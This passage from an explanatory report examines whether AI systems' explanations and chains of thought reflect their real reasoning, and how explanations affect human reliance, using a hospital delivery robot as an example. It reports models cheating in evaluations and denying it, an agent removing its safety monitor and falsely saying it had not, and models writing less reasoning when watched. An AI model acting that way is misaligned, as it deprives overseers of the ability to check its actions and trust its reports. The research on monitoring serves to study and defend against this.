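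The results depend a lot on the details of the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, well above Anthropic's figure for the same model, though the two experiments used different sets of cues. A version of DeepSeek without the reasoning training did so only 7 per cent of the time, so reasoning models are considerably more faithful on this measure. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the research, cites the finding that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A rate measured on exam questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for hospital deliveries.

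Hint experiments also examine only the cause the researchers planted. A model that mentions every hint may still leave out other influences that nobody thought to test.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought or reworded them, then checked whether the final answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

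Suppose an engineer changes "seven people outside ward 6" to "no people outside ward 6" in the agent's reasoning. If the agent still chooses radiology, the sentence about the crowd probably didn't matter. But the agent might also have noticed the mistake and gone back to the original count, in which case it did rely on the crowd. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports Parcalabescu and Frank's broader objection that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than how the model works inside.

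### When the model needs its reasoning

Hint experiments are in one respect an unfair test of written reasoning, because a model that has been given the answer doesn't need to work it out in its chain of thought. But when a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) separates two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative: the model may need it for the task, or may tend to disclose its reasoning anyway. In the experiments, models trained to write their mathematical reasoning in the style of a particular persona disclosed less of the reasoning that the task did not require, even though nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

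Companies use chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour, so researchers often measure monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition of monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs.

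The paper behind that result, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad actions and correctly passes 80 per cent of harmless ones scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A monitor that flags everything catches every bad action but passes no harmless ones, so it scores zero. On this measure, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving its further reasoning to the monitor also helped.

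These results are a good reason to keep and read chains of thought. A hospital that discarded its agent's reasoning because of the hint experiments would lose one of its better sources of warnings. For example, someone who reads that the agent plans to send a robot over the icy courtyard ramp can stop the robot.

But a warning can be useful without giving the true cause. The agent might reveal its plan for the ramp but leave out why it preferred that route. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that showing one of these properties does not establish the other. It describes two steps, from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and from that reasoning to the monitor, each with its own limits. A test of the monitor alone would not show whether the reasoning matches the computation.

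*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* also distinguishes influence (why the model gave an answer) from process (which steps it took). A task that requires written reasoning is more likely to reveal the process than the influence. To schedule forty deliveries, an agent may have to write out much of the schedule, so an engineer can follow how the agent built it. But the agent can do this without mentioning that it put ward 5 first because of a note from the head of logistics.

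### Working without written steps

The argument from necessity depends on the model's need to write things down, and that need is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

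The most striking result concerns mathematics problems that models solved without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests had reached only about 6 minutes. (The minutes describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.)

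A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

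OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, so this ability comes partly from the same progress that makes them more capable in general. Some changes to the network's design also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect indicators of how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but expects this monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

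Control matters because a model that can shape its reasoning can leave things out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI was still reassured by how poorly models controlled their reasoning. AISI now finds, as 凤凰网科技 reports, that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when instructed to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests gave explicit instructions, they don't establish how often models omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during a test that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model may therefore write different reasoning for an assessor than it would on the ward.

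A nurse could choose between the delivery agent's three routes in a few seconds. If a model can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without written steps, it can almost certainly choose a route without them, so anything it writes about the choice depends on its tendency to disclose its reasoning. The need for written steps can be a reason to rely on what the agent writes about a difficult schedule, but it gives very little reason to rely on what it writes about the short, routine decisions that make up most of its day.

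### Explanations after the fact and a false denial

AISI got poor results when it tried to fill the gaps by asking agents what they had done. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. The rules limited which systems they could attack. Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being instructed to, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software.

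When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. Such an answer is still useful to an investigator, who can check the admitted action against the rules.

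The models' chains of thought did not reliably supply the missing information either, and often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the action, because it determines how much it writes before each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had given a false account of its actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had assigned the agent to migrate a program. The agent removed the program's connection to a safety monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra.

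The agent had considered whether to keep the monitoring, but took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggests this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but admits that it has no "satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times, the company hasn't determined whether the agent was following its instructions too zealously or tends to evade monitoring.

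Over-persistence explains the removal better than the denial. An agent trying to make two programs match has a reason to delete the code that differs, but it doesn't need to deny the deletion. The model may have written what is usually true at the end of a successful migration, its training may have favoured reassuring reports, or it may have been concealing what it did. Each of these would produce the same sentence, and asking the agent to explain its denial would only produce another account open to the same three explanations.

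The user did not have to rely on the agent's word, because comparing the program before and after would have shown that the monitor was missing. The agent's earlier reasoning may also have been useful. OpenAI reports, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, that its agents' reasoning remained transparent when they tried to weaken monitoring, although it also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become significantly less monitorable overall. An investigator who has the reasoning, the program and the agent's later statement should therefore give the statement the least weight.

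### Whether models can report their internal states

To answer honestly about a past decision, a model needs some access to what happened inside its network. Lindsey (2025), in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this access by planting an internal state. Lindsey first found the pattern of activity that represents a concept, for instance by comparing the network's internal values for text in capitals with those for ordinary text. Lindsey then added the pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

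With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In some cases it reported the injection before the concept had affected its output, so it can't have inferred this by rereading its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the nurse's question. The researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model normally described the word as an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to the network's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model's answer about its own intention therefore depends partly on its internal state, but the model can also give what amounts to a sincere explanation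 of an intention that somebody else put there.

If the delivery agent reports something unusual about its internal state, an engineer has a reason to investigate. The engineer learns very little from the absence of such a report, because Opus 4.1 detected only about 20 per cent of injections even under favourable conditions.

Training can make models' reports about their own choices more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, using randomly generated weights for features of the options. The training examples contained the choices but never stated the weights, but the models could still report the weights with some accuracy. Further training on accurate reports improved the models' accuracy, including on choices outside that training.

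In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on networks, such as which parts of an input affected an output and what would happen if researchers changed certain internal values. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models have some privileged access to their own workings.

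Engineers could similarly rerun thousands of the delivery agent's recorded decisions without the crowd count, note which routes changed, and train the agent to predict the result. If the agent then reported that it would have taken the usual route in an empty corridor, they could check the report by running that case. But if the training answers come from post-hoc attribution, the agent will also learn to reproduce that method's mistakes.

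### Training models to admit misconduct

A model may be able to report what it did but have no incentive to do so. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to create that incentive by rewarding honesty separately. After answering a request, GPT-5 Thinking wrote a confession that listed the instructions it should have followed and said whether it had followed them. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that had cheated to earn a high reward could admit it without reducing that reward.

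Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure is a share of all cases, so the proportion of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. That proportion would be about 9 per cent if it broke them half the time, and 44 per cent if it broke them 10 per cent of the time. The model also can't confess a violation it doesn't recognise, which could be a common problem if many of the models in AISI's tests really did think their cheating was allowed.

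Training the chain of thought is riskier. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless may learn to produce such reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Even leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. One concern raised in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward, so habits learned in one may spread to the other.

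Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to reward reasoning without a monitor to please. The reward depends on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the model's output Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the reader's uncertainty before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | Z) is the reader's average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose the delivery agent is equally likely to choose either of two routes, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If its reasoning lets a reader predict the route with 90 per cent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning reduced the uncertainty by 0.53 bits.

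The researchers tested this training on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less monitorable, for example by training them to write less or to get past a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In unaltered models, this training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

The reward does not require the reasoning to give the real cause. If the agent always follows the note from the head of logistics but writes "ward 6 is crowded" whenever it is about to choose radiology, its reasoning predicts the route perfectly and earns the full reward. An engineer could find the real cause by removing the note and changing the crowd count in separate tests, to see which one affects the route.

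## How explanations change trust and reliance

Engineers often build self-explaining systems to win people's trust. Beyer and colleagues give this as a main motive for the field, and Gajcin and colleagues present EARL partly as a remedy for users' lack of trust in learned controllers. But trusting the delivery robot more doesn't necessarily help a nurse, because some of its adaptations are wrong. For safety, the explanation has to help her accept the right adaptations and stop the wrong ones.

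### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or overrides a system's output. The two don't always match. A nurse may distrust a robot but let it make a strange detour because she is busy, or trust it and still send it back out of habit.

Reliance is calibrated when people accept the system's correct outputs and override its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and overriding a correct one is underreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that overreliance can also mean letting an AI system make a decision it should not be making. For example, a nurse might let the robot decide which of two patients gets medicine first.

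*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reports a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust across 90 studies. This is decent evidence that people tend to trust systems that explain themselves more than systems that don't. However, it doesn't show that their trust is better calibrated, because explanations that raised trust in good and bad systems alike would produce the same correlation.

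Satisfaction ratings have the same problem. If a nurse gives the robot's messages four out of five, her rating doesn't show whether the robot was right when she accepted its detours. Ratings can even favour the worse design. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that pushed people to think for themselves, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its robot's messages by survey could easily pick ones that lead to worse decisions.

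### More correct decisions and more accepted errors

Suppose the robot's adaptations are right 80 per cent of the time, and a nurse can accept or override each one. Without explanations, nurses accept 80 per cent of the right adaptations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 100 adaptations:

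| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right but overridden | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong and overridden | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong but accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 78 |

The explanations made nurses accept more adaptations, both right and wrong, but the acceptance rate rose more for the wrong ones. Accepted errors rose from 8 to 14. The gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 40 percentage points to 20, so the nurses became worse at telling right adaptations from wrong ones. If a trial reported only the last row, explanations would appear to help a little.

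The explanations prevent eight mistaken overrides but add six accepted errors, so they are worthwhile only if an accepted error does less than 8/6, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a mistaken override. If a mistaken override wastes 40 seconds and an accepted error delays the medicine by five minutes, the explanations save 320 seconds but add 1,800 seconds of delay.

The result also depends on how often the robot is right. If a is that proportion, explanations change the proportion of correct decisions by

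0.10a − 0.30(1 − a),

which is positive only when a is above 0.75. With a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time, the same messages and the same nurses would make two *fewer* correct decisions in every 100. Researchers who set the accuracy of the AI in an experiment can therefore determine, without meaning to, whether explanations appear to help.

A nurse who accepted everything would be right 80 per cent of the time, a higher rate than in either column. But she would also accept all 20 errors, and she is there mainly to catch them.

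### Experiments with adaptive systems

Few researchers have tested explanations of adaptive systems on people. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) asked 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, to use XRL-DINE, a dashboard that explained the controller of a simulated web application. The controller adds or removes servers and adjusts how much optional content visitors get. It has a separate part for each of its goals (user satisfaction, revenue and running costs), so the dashboard can show which goal contributed most to a decision. The dashboard also flags decisions the controller was uncertain about.

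The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about the controller's behaviour and got 76 per cent right, compared with 21 per cent for random guessing. The effect was large (r = 0.82, where 1 is the maximum). They did worst, at 72 per cent, on questions about why the controller had preferred one action to another and how certain it had been. Their ratings of the dashboard's usefulness were 64 per cent positive.

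As first reported, the study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues considered a comparison unfair because engineers without the dashboard would have had to guess. That may be true of some questions, but engineers with an ordinary plot of servers and requests would probably have done better than chance on others. The analysis excluded another 23 people who only partly completed the questionnaire. The study is good evidence that engineers can learn to read such a dashboard, which matters for debugging. It doesn't measure reliance, because nobody had to accept or override an adaptation.

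Kridalukmana and colleagues used a driving simulator, which is closer to the nurse's situation because a driver has to supervise the car while it acts. *Self-Explaining Abilities of an Intelligent Agent for Transparency in a Collaborative Driving Context* (2022) covers two situations, traffic lights and overtaking. It reports that the new method potentially searches through fewer possible reasons for an explanation, computes faster and imposes a lower cognitive workload, and it presents this as important for calibrating trust. But the thesis behind the work, Kridalukmana's *Human-Autonomy Teaming with a Supportive Situation Awareness Model* (2021), evaluates the explanations by comparing the complexity of the new method with that of an older one. A faster explanation gives the driver more time to react, but these results don't show whether drivers take over at the right moments.

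The route-planning study by Garlan's group is a better guide to reliance, because its participants had to decide whether individual plans suited them. But they could take their time, while a nurse usually sees a robot's adaptation after it has begun, so she accepts it by doing nothing. This probably makes overreliance more likely with robots than with systems that wait for an answer.

### What the meta-analyses found

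Most experiments on reliance use an ordinary decision aid. The participant sees a case and an AI system's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and makes the final decision. Meta-analyses combine these experiments by converting each result to a standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given both recommendations and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most of that gain came from the recommendations. Adding explanations to recommendations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a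 bell curve, the average person given explanations as well would outperform about 54 per cent of people given only recommendations, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

Even 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with a low risk of bias found a difference of only 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those with a high risk found 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactuals, which Gajcin and colleagues describe as intuitive and user-friendly, showed a difference of −0.02, with a wide margin of error.

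*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a harder test, comparing a person working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two (effect size −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), though it did better than people working alone (effect size 0.64). Explanations had no significant effect on either comparison.

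Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination gained 0.46 over people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, training nurses to recognise a bad detour may do more to calibrate their reliance on the robot than rewording its messages.

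Both meta-analyses measure overall performance, so they can't rule out the pattern in the worked example. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they prevent some mistakes and cause others.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two kinds of mistake separately. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the system broke its advice into parts. The first figure is almost the same as the gain in the worked example, but here, reassuringly, participants did not override wrong advice measurably less often. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

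*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* suggests how the benefits and harms of explanations could cancel out. In an online experiment, 200 participants classified prices with the help of an AI system, and some of them also saw which features had influenced its answer. The explanations directly reduced "negative consultations", roughly cases where consulting the AI did more harm than good. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, which in turn increased negative consultations. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker because the researchers varied the explanations but not people's trust or sense of responsibility.

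### Empty and deceptive explanations

A message may influence people even if it explains nothing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which poor explanations still significantly affected what people did and believed. It also cites evidence that people often don't think about the content of an explanation unless something forces them to.

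The delivery robot could display "Changing route to optimise delivery" at every detour. The message gives the nurse no reason and nothing to check, but she might still accept more detours because of it. A trial of the robot's explanations should include a group that sees only this message. If that group accepts as many detours as the group that sees real reasons, the reasons probably make little difference to acceptance.

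Danry and colleagues tested plausible but misleading explanations. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of this feedback was deceptive. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that met their quality standards.

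False verdicts were more convincing with an explanation than without one. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, increasing belief in false headlines and reducing belief in true ones. Neither a habit of careful thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people. Explanations were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given, so people noticed some bad logic.

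At least one of the published trivia examples seems to have its labels reversed. The statement "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so participants who believed the explanation would have been right. This casts some doubt on the trivia results, but not on the results for headlines.

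The experiment is a serious warning about language-model agents, which can produce a fluent reason for anything they have done. It is less informative about a robot in plain view, because participants mostly had to judge the headlines from what they already knew. A nurse who reads a robot's explanation that the corridor outside ward 6 is full can sometimes check by looking.

### When checking is worth the effort

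Some earlier work treats overreliance as people's default response to an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people choose, often unconsciously, whether checking is worth the effort. In simplified form, a person checks when

q × L > c,

where q is the probability that the system is wrong, L is the loss from accepting an error and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the robot is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a wrong detour costs five minutes, so that the nurse can expect to lose 0.2 × 300 = 60 seconds by accepting without checking. Walking to ward 6 to look at the corridor takes two minutes, so she accepts the detour. The message "Corridor full" does not change this, because she would still have to walk there to find out whether it was true. If the robot's screen also shows a live picture of the corridor, she can check in 5 seconds, and it becomes worthwhile.

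Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants in total, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI system suggested one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the path to that exit highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following it. Other participants got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which has the same information but is much harder to check.

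Consistent with the account, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. In a small maze, people could find the exit themselves almost as quickly as they could check the highlighted path, so the path saved them little effort.

The maze is an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. People were checking the answer rather than how the AI had reached it, so the highlighted path, like the message on the robot's screen, could be useful without being faithful.

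The ease of checking accounts for much of the disagreement between studies:

| Study | Task | How people could check the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Choosing the exit from a maze | Follow the path and look for a crossed wall | Less overreliance when the maze was hard and the path easy to follow |
| Garlan's group | Judging a robot's route | Compare two sets of figures with their own priorities | Better at recognising unsuitable plans |
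| *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* | Classifying prices | Use what they knew about prices | Direct benefit, but more overreliance through trust |
| Danry and colleagues | Judging headlines and trivia | Use what they knew about the subject | More belief in false headlines |

The studies differ in other ways too, such as how often the AI was wrong and whether the explanations were designed to mislead, so the pattern in the table is not proof.

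Long written explanations are especially likely to be a problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe them if they sound plausible, without checking closely whether they are accurate or consistent. The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since that user is more likely to reject good advice. This seems sensible if the system can tell when low trust is a mistake. A nurse who has just seen the robot take two bad detours has good reason to doubt the third, and a reassuring message could weaken that doubt.

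In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations left reliance roughly unchanged, but showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. A confidence figure takes a second to read, so checking takes little effort. It helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence had no significant effect across their experiments.

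People also need the time and knowledge to check. A nurse pushing a bed can't spare even 5 seconds to look at a picture. She could quickly read a message reporting a position error of 14 centimetres, but unlike the robot's technician, she may not know whether that is a lot. The radiologists who did better with highlighted X-rays had time to look at the marked area and knew what a lesion looks like.

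People with the same information may react differently. Cau and Spano (2025) compared participants by need for cognition, which is roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. Misleading explanations may therefore mislead even the most thoughtful nurses.

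### Feedback and rare errors

People can learn when to rely on a system only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten included a condition with feedback.

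When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect −0.31, 95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (effect 0.30), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). The first estimate used 148 results and the second only 24. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues found effects in the same direction after allowing for each of the factors in the original meta-analysis, but they agree that only new experiments can establish the cause.

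Giving feedback afterwards is a promising idea for the delivery robot, because a nurse who accepts a detour rarely learns whether the usual corridor was clear. If the robot keeps records of the kind Klös proposed, with expected and actual effects side by side, it could tell her that the detour took a minute longer than predicted. To report whether the usual route would have been quicker, it would also need data on the corridor it avoided, perhaps from another robot.

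The nurse's experience can also go out of date. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out that people have to recalibrate their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates. A self-adaptive robot may change its own rules, so a nurse who has learned over several months that its detours are reliable could be wrong about the next one.

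Testing reliance on a very reliable robot is difficult because it makes few errors. To detect an increase from 40 to 70 per cent in the share of wrong adaptations that people accept, a trial would need about 42 wrong adaptations in each group, assuming that the judgements are independent and the researchers use the usual statistical standards. Each group would therefore need 210 adaptations in total if the robot is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and 4,200 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

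Researchers can avoid waiting for errors by planting them in a simulator, but this changes the behaviour they want to measure. A nurse who has seen one detour in five go wrong has good reason to look at a picture of the corridor for 5 seconds. If the robot is wrong only 1 per cent of the time and a wrong detour wastes 300 seconds, she can expect to lose just 0.01 × 300 = 3 seconds by not looking, so a 5-second check no longer seems worthwhile. A trial with many planted errors could therefore make nurses seem much better at catching mistakes than they would be on the ward.

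## Measuring whether an explanation is correct and what it is worth as evidence

Trials with nurses measure how people react to the delivery robot's messages, but not how often the messages are right. People need to know the error rate to decide how far to rely on the messages. Engineers can measure it by checking the messages in situations where they already know the true answer.

### Planting a known cause

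When a real robot fails, people usually can't observe the true cause directly. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves in a simulator, where a robot arm picks up objects from a table. They weaken its grip, make the object heavier or make the surface more slippery, so they know why the object fell.

Engineers could test the message "Slowing: person ahead" in a similar way. Suppose they cover the glass doors outside ward 6, so that the robot has no other reason to slow, and send a volunteer into the corridor 200 times. The robot slows every time and gives the person as the reason 180 times, or 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 93 per cent. (These figures and the robot's other results in this section are invented.) The interval accounts only for chance variation in 200 runs, and it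 applies to the ward only if conditions there resemble the trials.

The engineers should plant faults in addition to people. *BT-Agent* (2026), which describes software agents that run on robots, lists useful examples, including an out-of-date position, a blocked route, and a step that reports success although the robot has not completed it. The last would reveal whether an explainer simply copies the robot's status reports.

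An explanation can name the true cause and still be bad because it also names false ones. A robot that said "Slowing: person ahead, position uncertain or battery low" whenever it slowed would include the true cause nearly every time. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether an explanation contained the true root cause and whether it contained anything false, and counted it as accurate only if it passed both checks. They tested a home robot on 180 combinations of scenario and question. A system with a specialised explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or asking people for help, did significantly better on both checks than simpler designs.

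Knowing why explanations fail is also useful. *RAIDER* (2025), which uses a language-model agent to find and explain problems with a robot's actions, reports that 88.83 per cent of the agent's explanations were correct. In 47 per cent of the failures, the agent had not made all the necessary checks, which engineers could perhaps fix by making the checks compulsory. In another 26 per cent, it had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion.

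Planted causes can leave clues that real ones would not. In one of Pathak and Krishna's tests, a program used camera images to work out why the arm had failed to put an object into a container, and was right 99.8 per cent of the time. But one of the planted causes involved moving the container, so the program had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture. From new camera angles, its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent. If the volunteer outside ward 6 always wears a yellow jacket, the robot's explainer could also score well by recognising the jacket.

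Pathak and Krishna accept a score only if it holds up with new camera angles and scene appearances, falls to chance when they shuffle the training labels, and is measured on test examples from different simulation runs than the training examples.

An explainer also needs data that contain the cause. When the arm dropped an object, a program could identify the cause 99 per cent of the time from the forces on the wrist and gripper, but no program got above 55 per cent from the camera images. Six language models that can read images did no better with the camera images than a rule that always guesses the most common cause. When Pathak and Krishna gave them the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than that rule. A robot whose explainer receives only camera images may therefore give poor explanations even if its language model is very capable.

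### Removing the named cause

If the robot slowed because of a nurse, it should have kept its speed without her. Engineers can test this by replaying the run in a simulator with the nurse removed.

This test can miss a real cause if there is a backup. Suppose the robot checks for people first and, if it finds one, skips the check of its position estimate. The nurse made it slow down, but without her it checks the estimate, finds that it is poor and slows down anyway, so the test wrongly suggests that she made no difference. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), which deals with malfunctions in robots controlled by large learned models, uses a definition of cause that handles this. Engineers remove the nurse but leave the position check skipped, as it was in the real run. The robot now keeps its speed, so she counts as a cause.

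The paper also grades causes by how many backups they have. A cause with no backup has a responsibility of 1, a cause with one backup has 1/2, and a cause with ten has 1/11. The nurse would have a responsibility of 1/2, so an assessor would see that a faulty position estimate could have had the same effect.

Removal tests share a weakness with SHAP, because whatever replaces the missing feature can affect the result. If engineers cut the nurse out of the camera picture, the blurred patch might itself change the robot's speed. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how large this problem can be. The study planted a hint in questions to language models, then altered the models' internal values along a direction that seemed to represent the hint. In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that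 effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore counts only the excess over a matched control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

For the robot, the control could be removing an empty trolley of about the same size. If removing the nurse raises the speed by 0.7 metres per second and removing the trolley raises it by 0.5, only the difference of 0.2 is evidence about the nurse. Eftekharizadeh also argues that a failed test shows only that the cause is "not established", because the cause may have acted through a route the test didn't cover. An assessor therefore can't treat one failed removal test as proof that a message was false.

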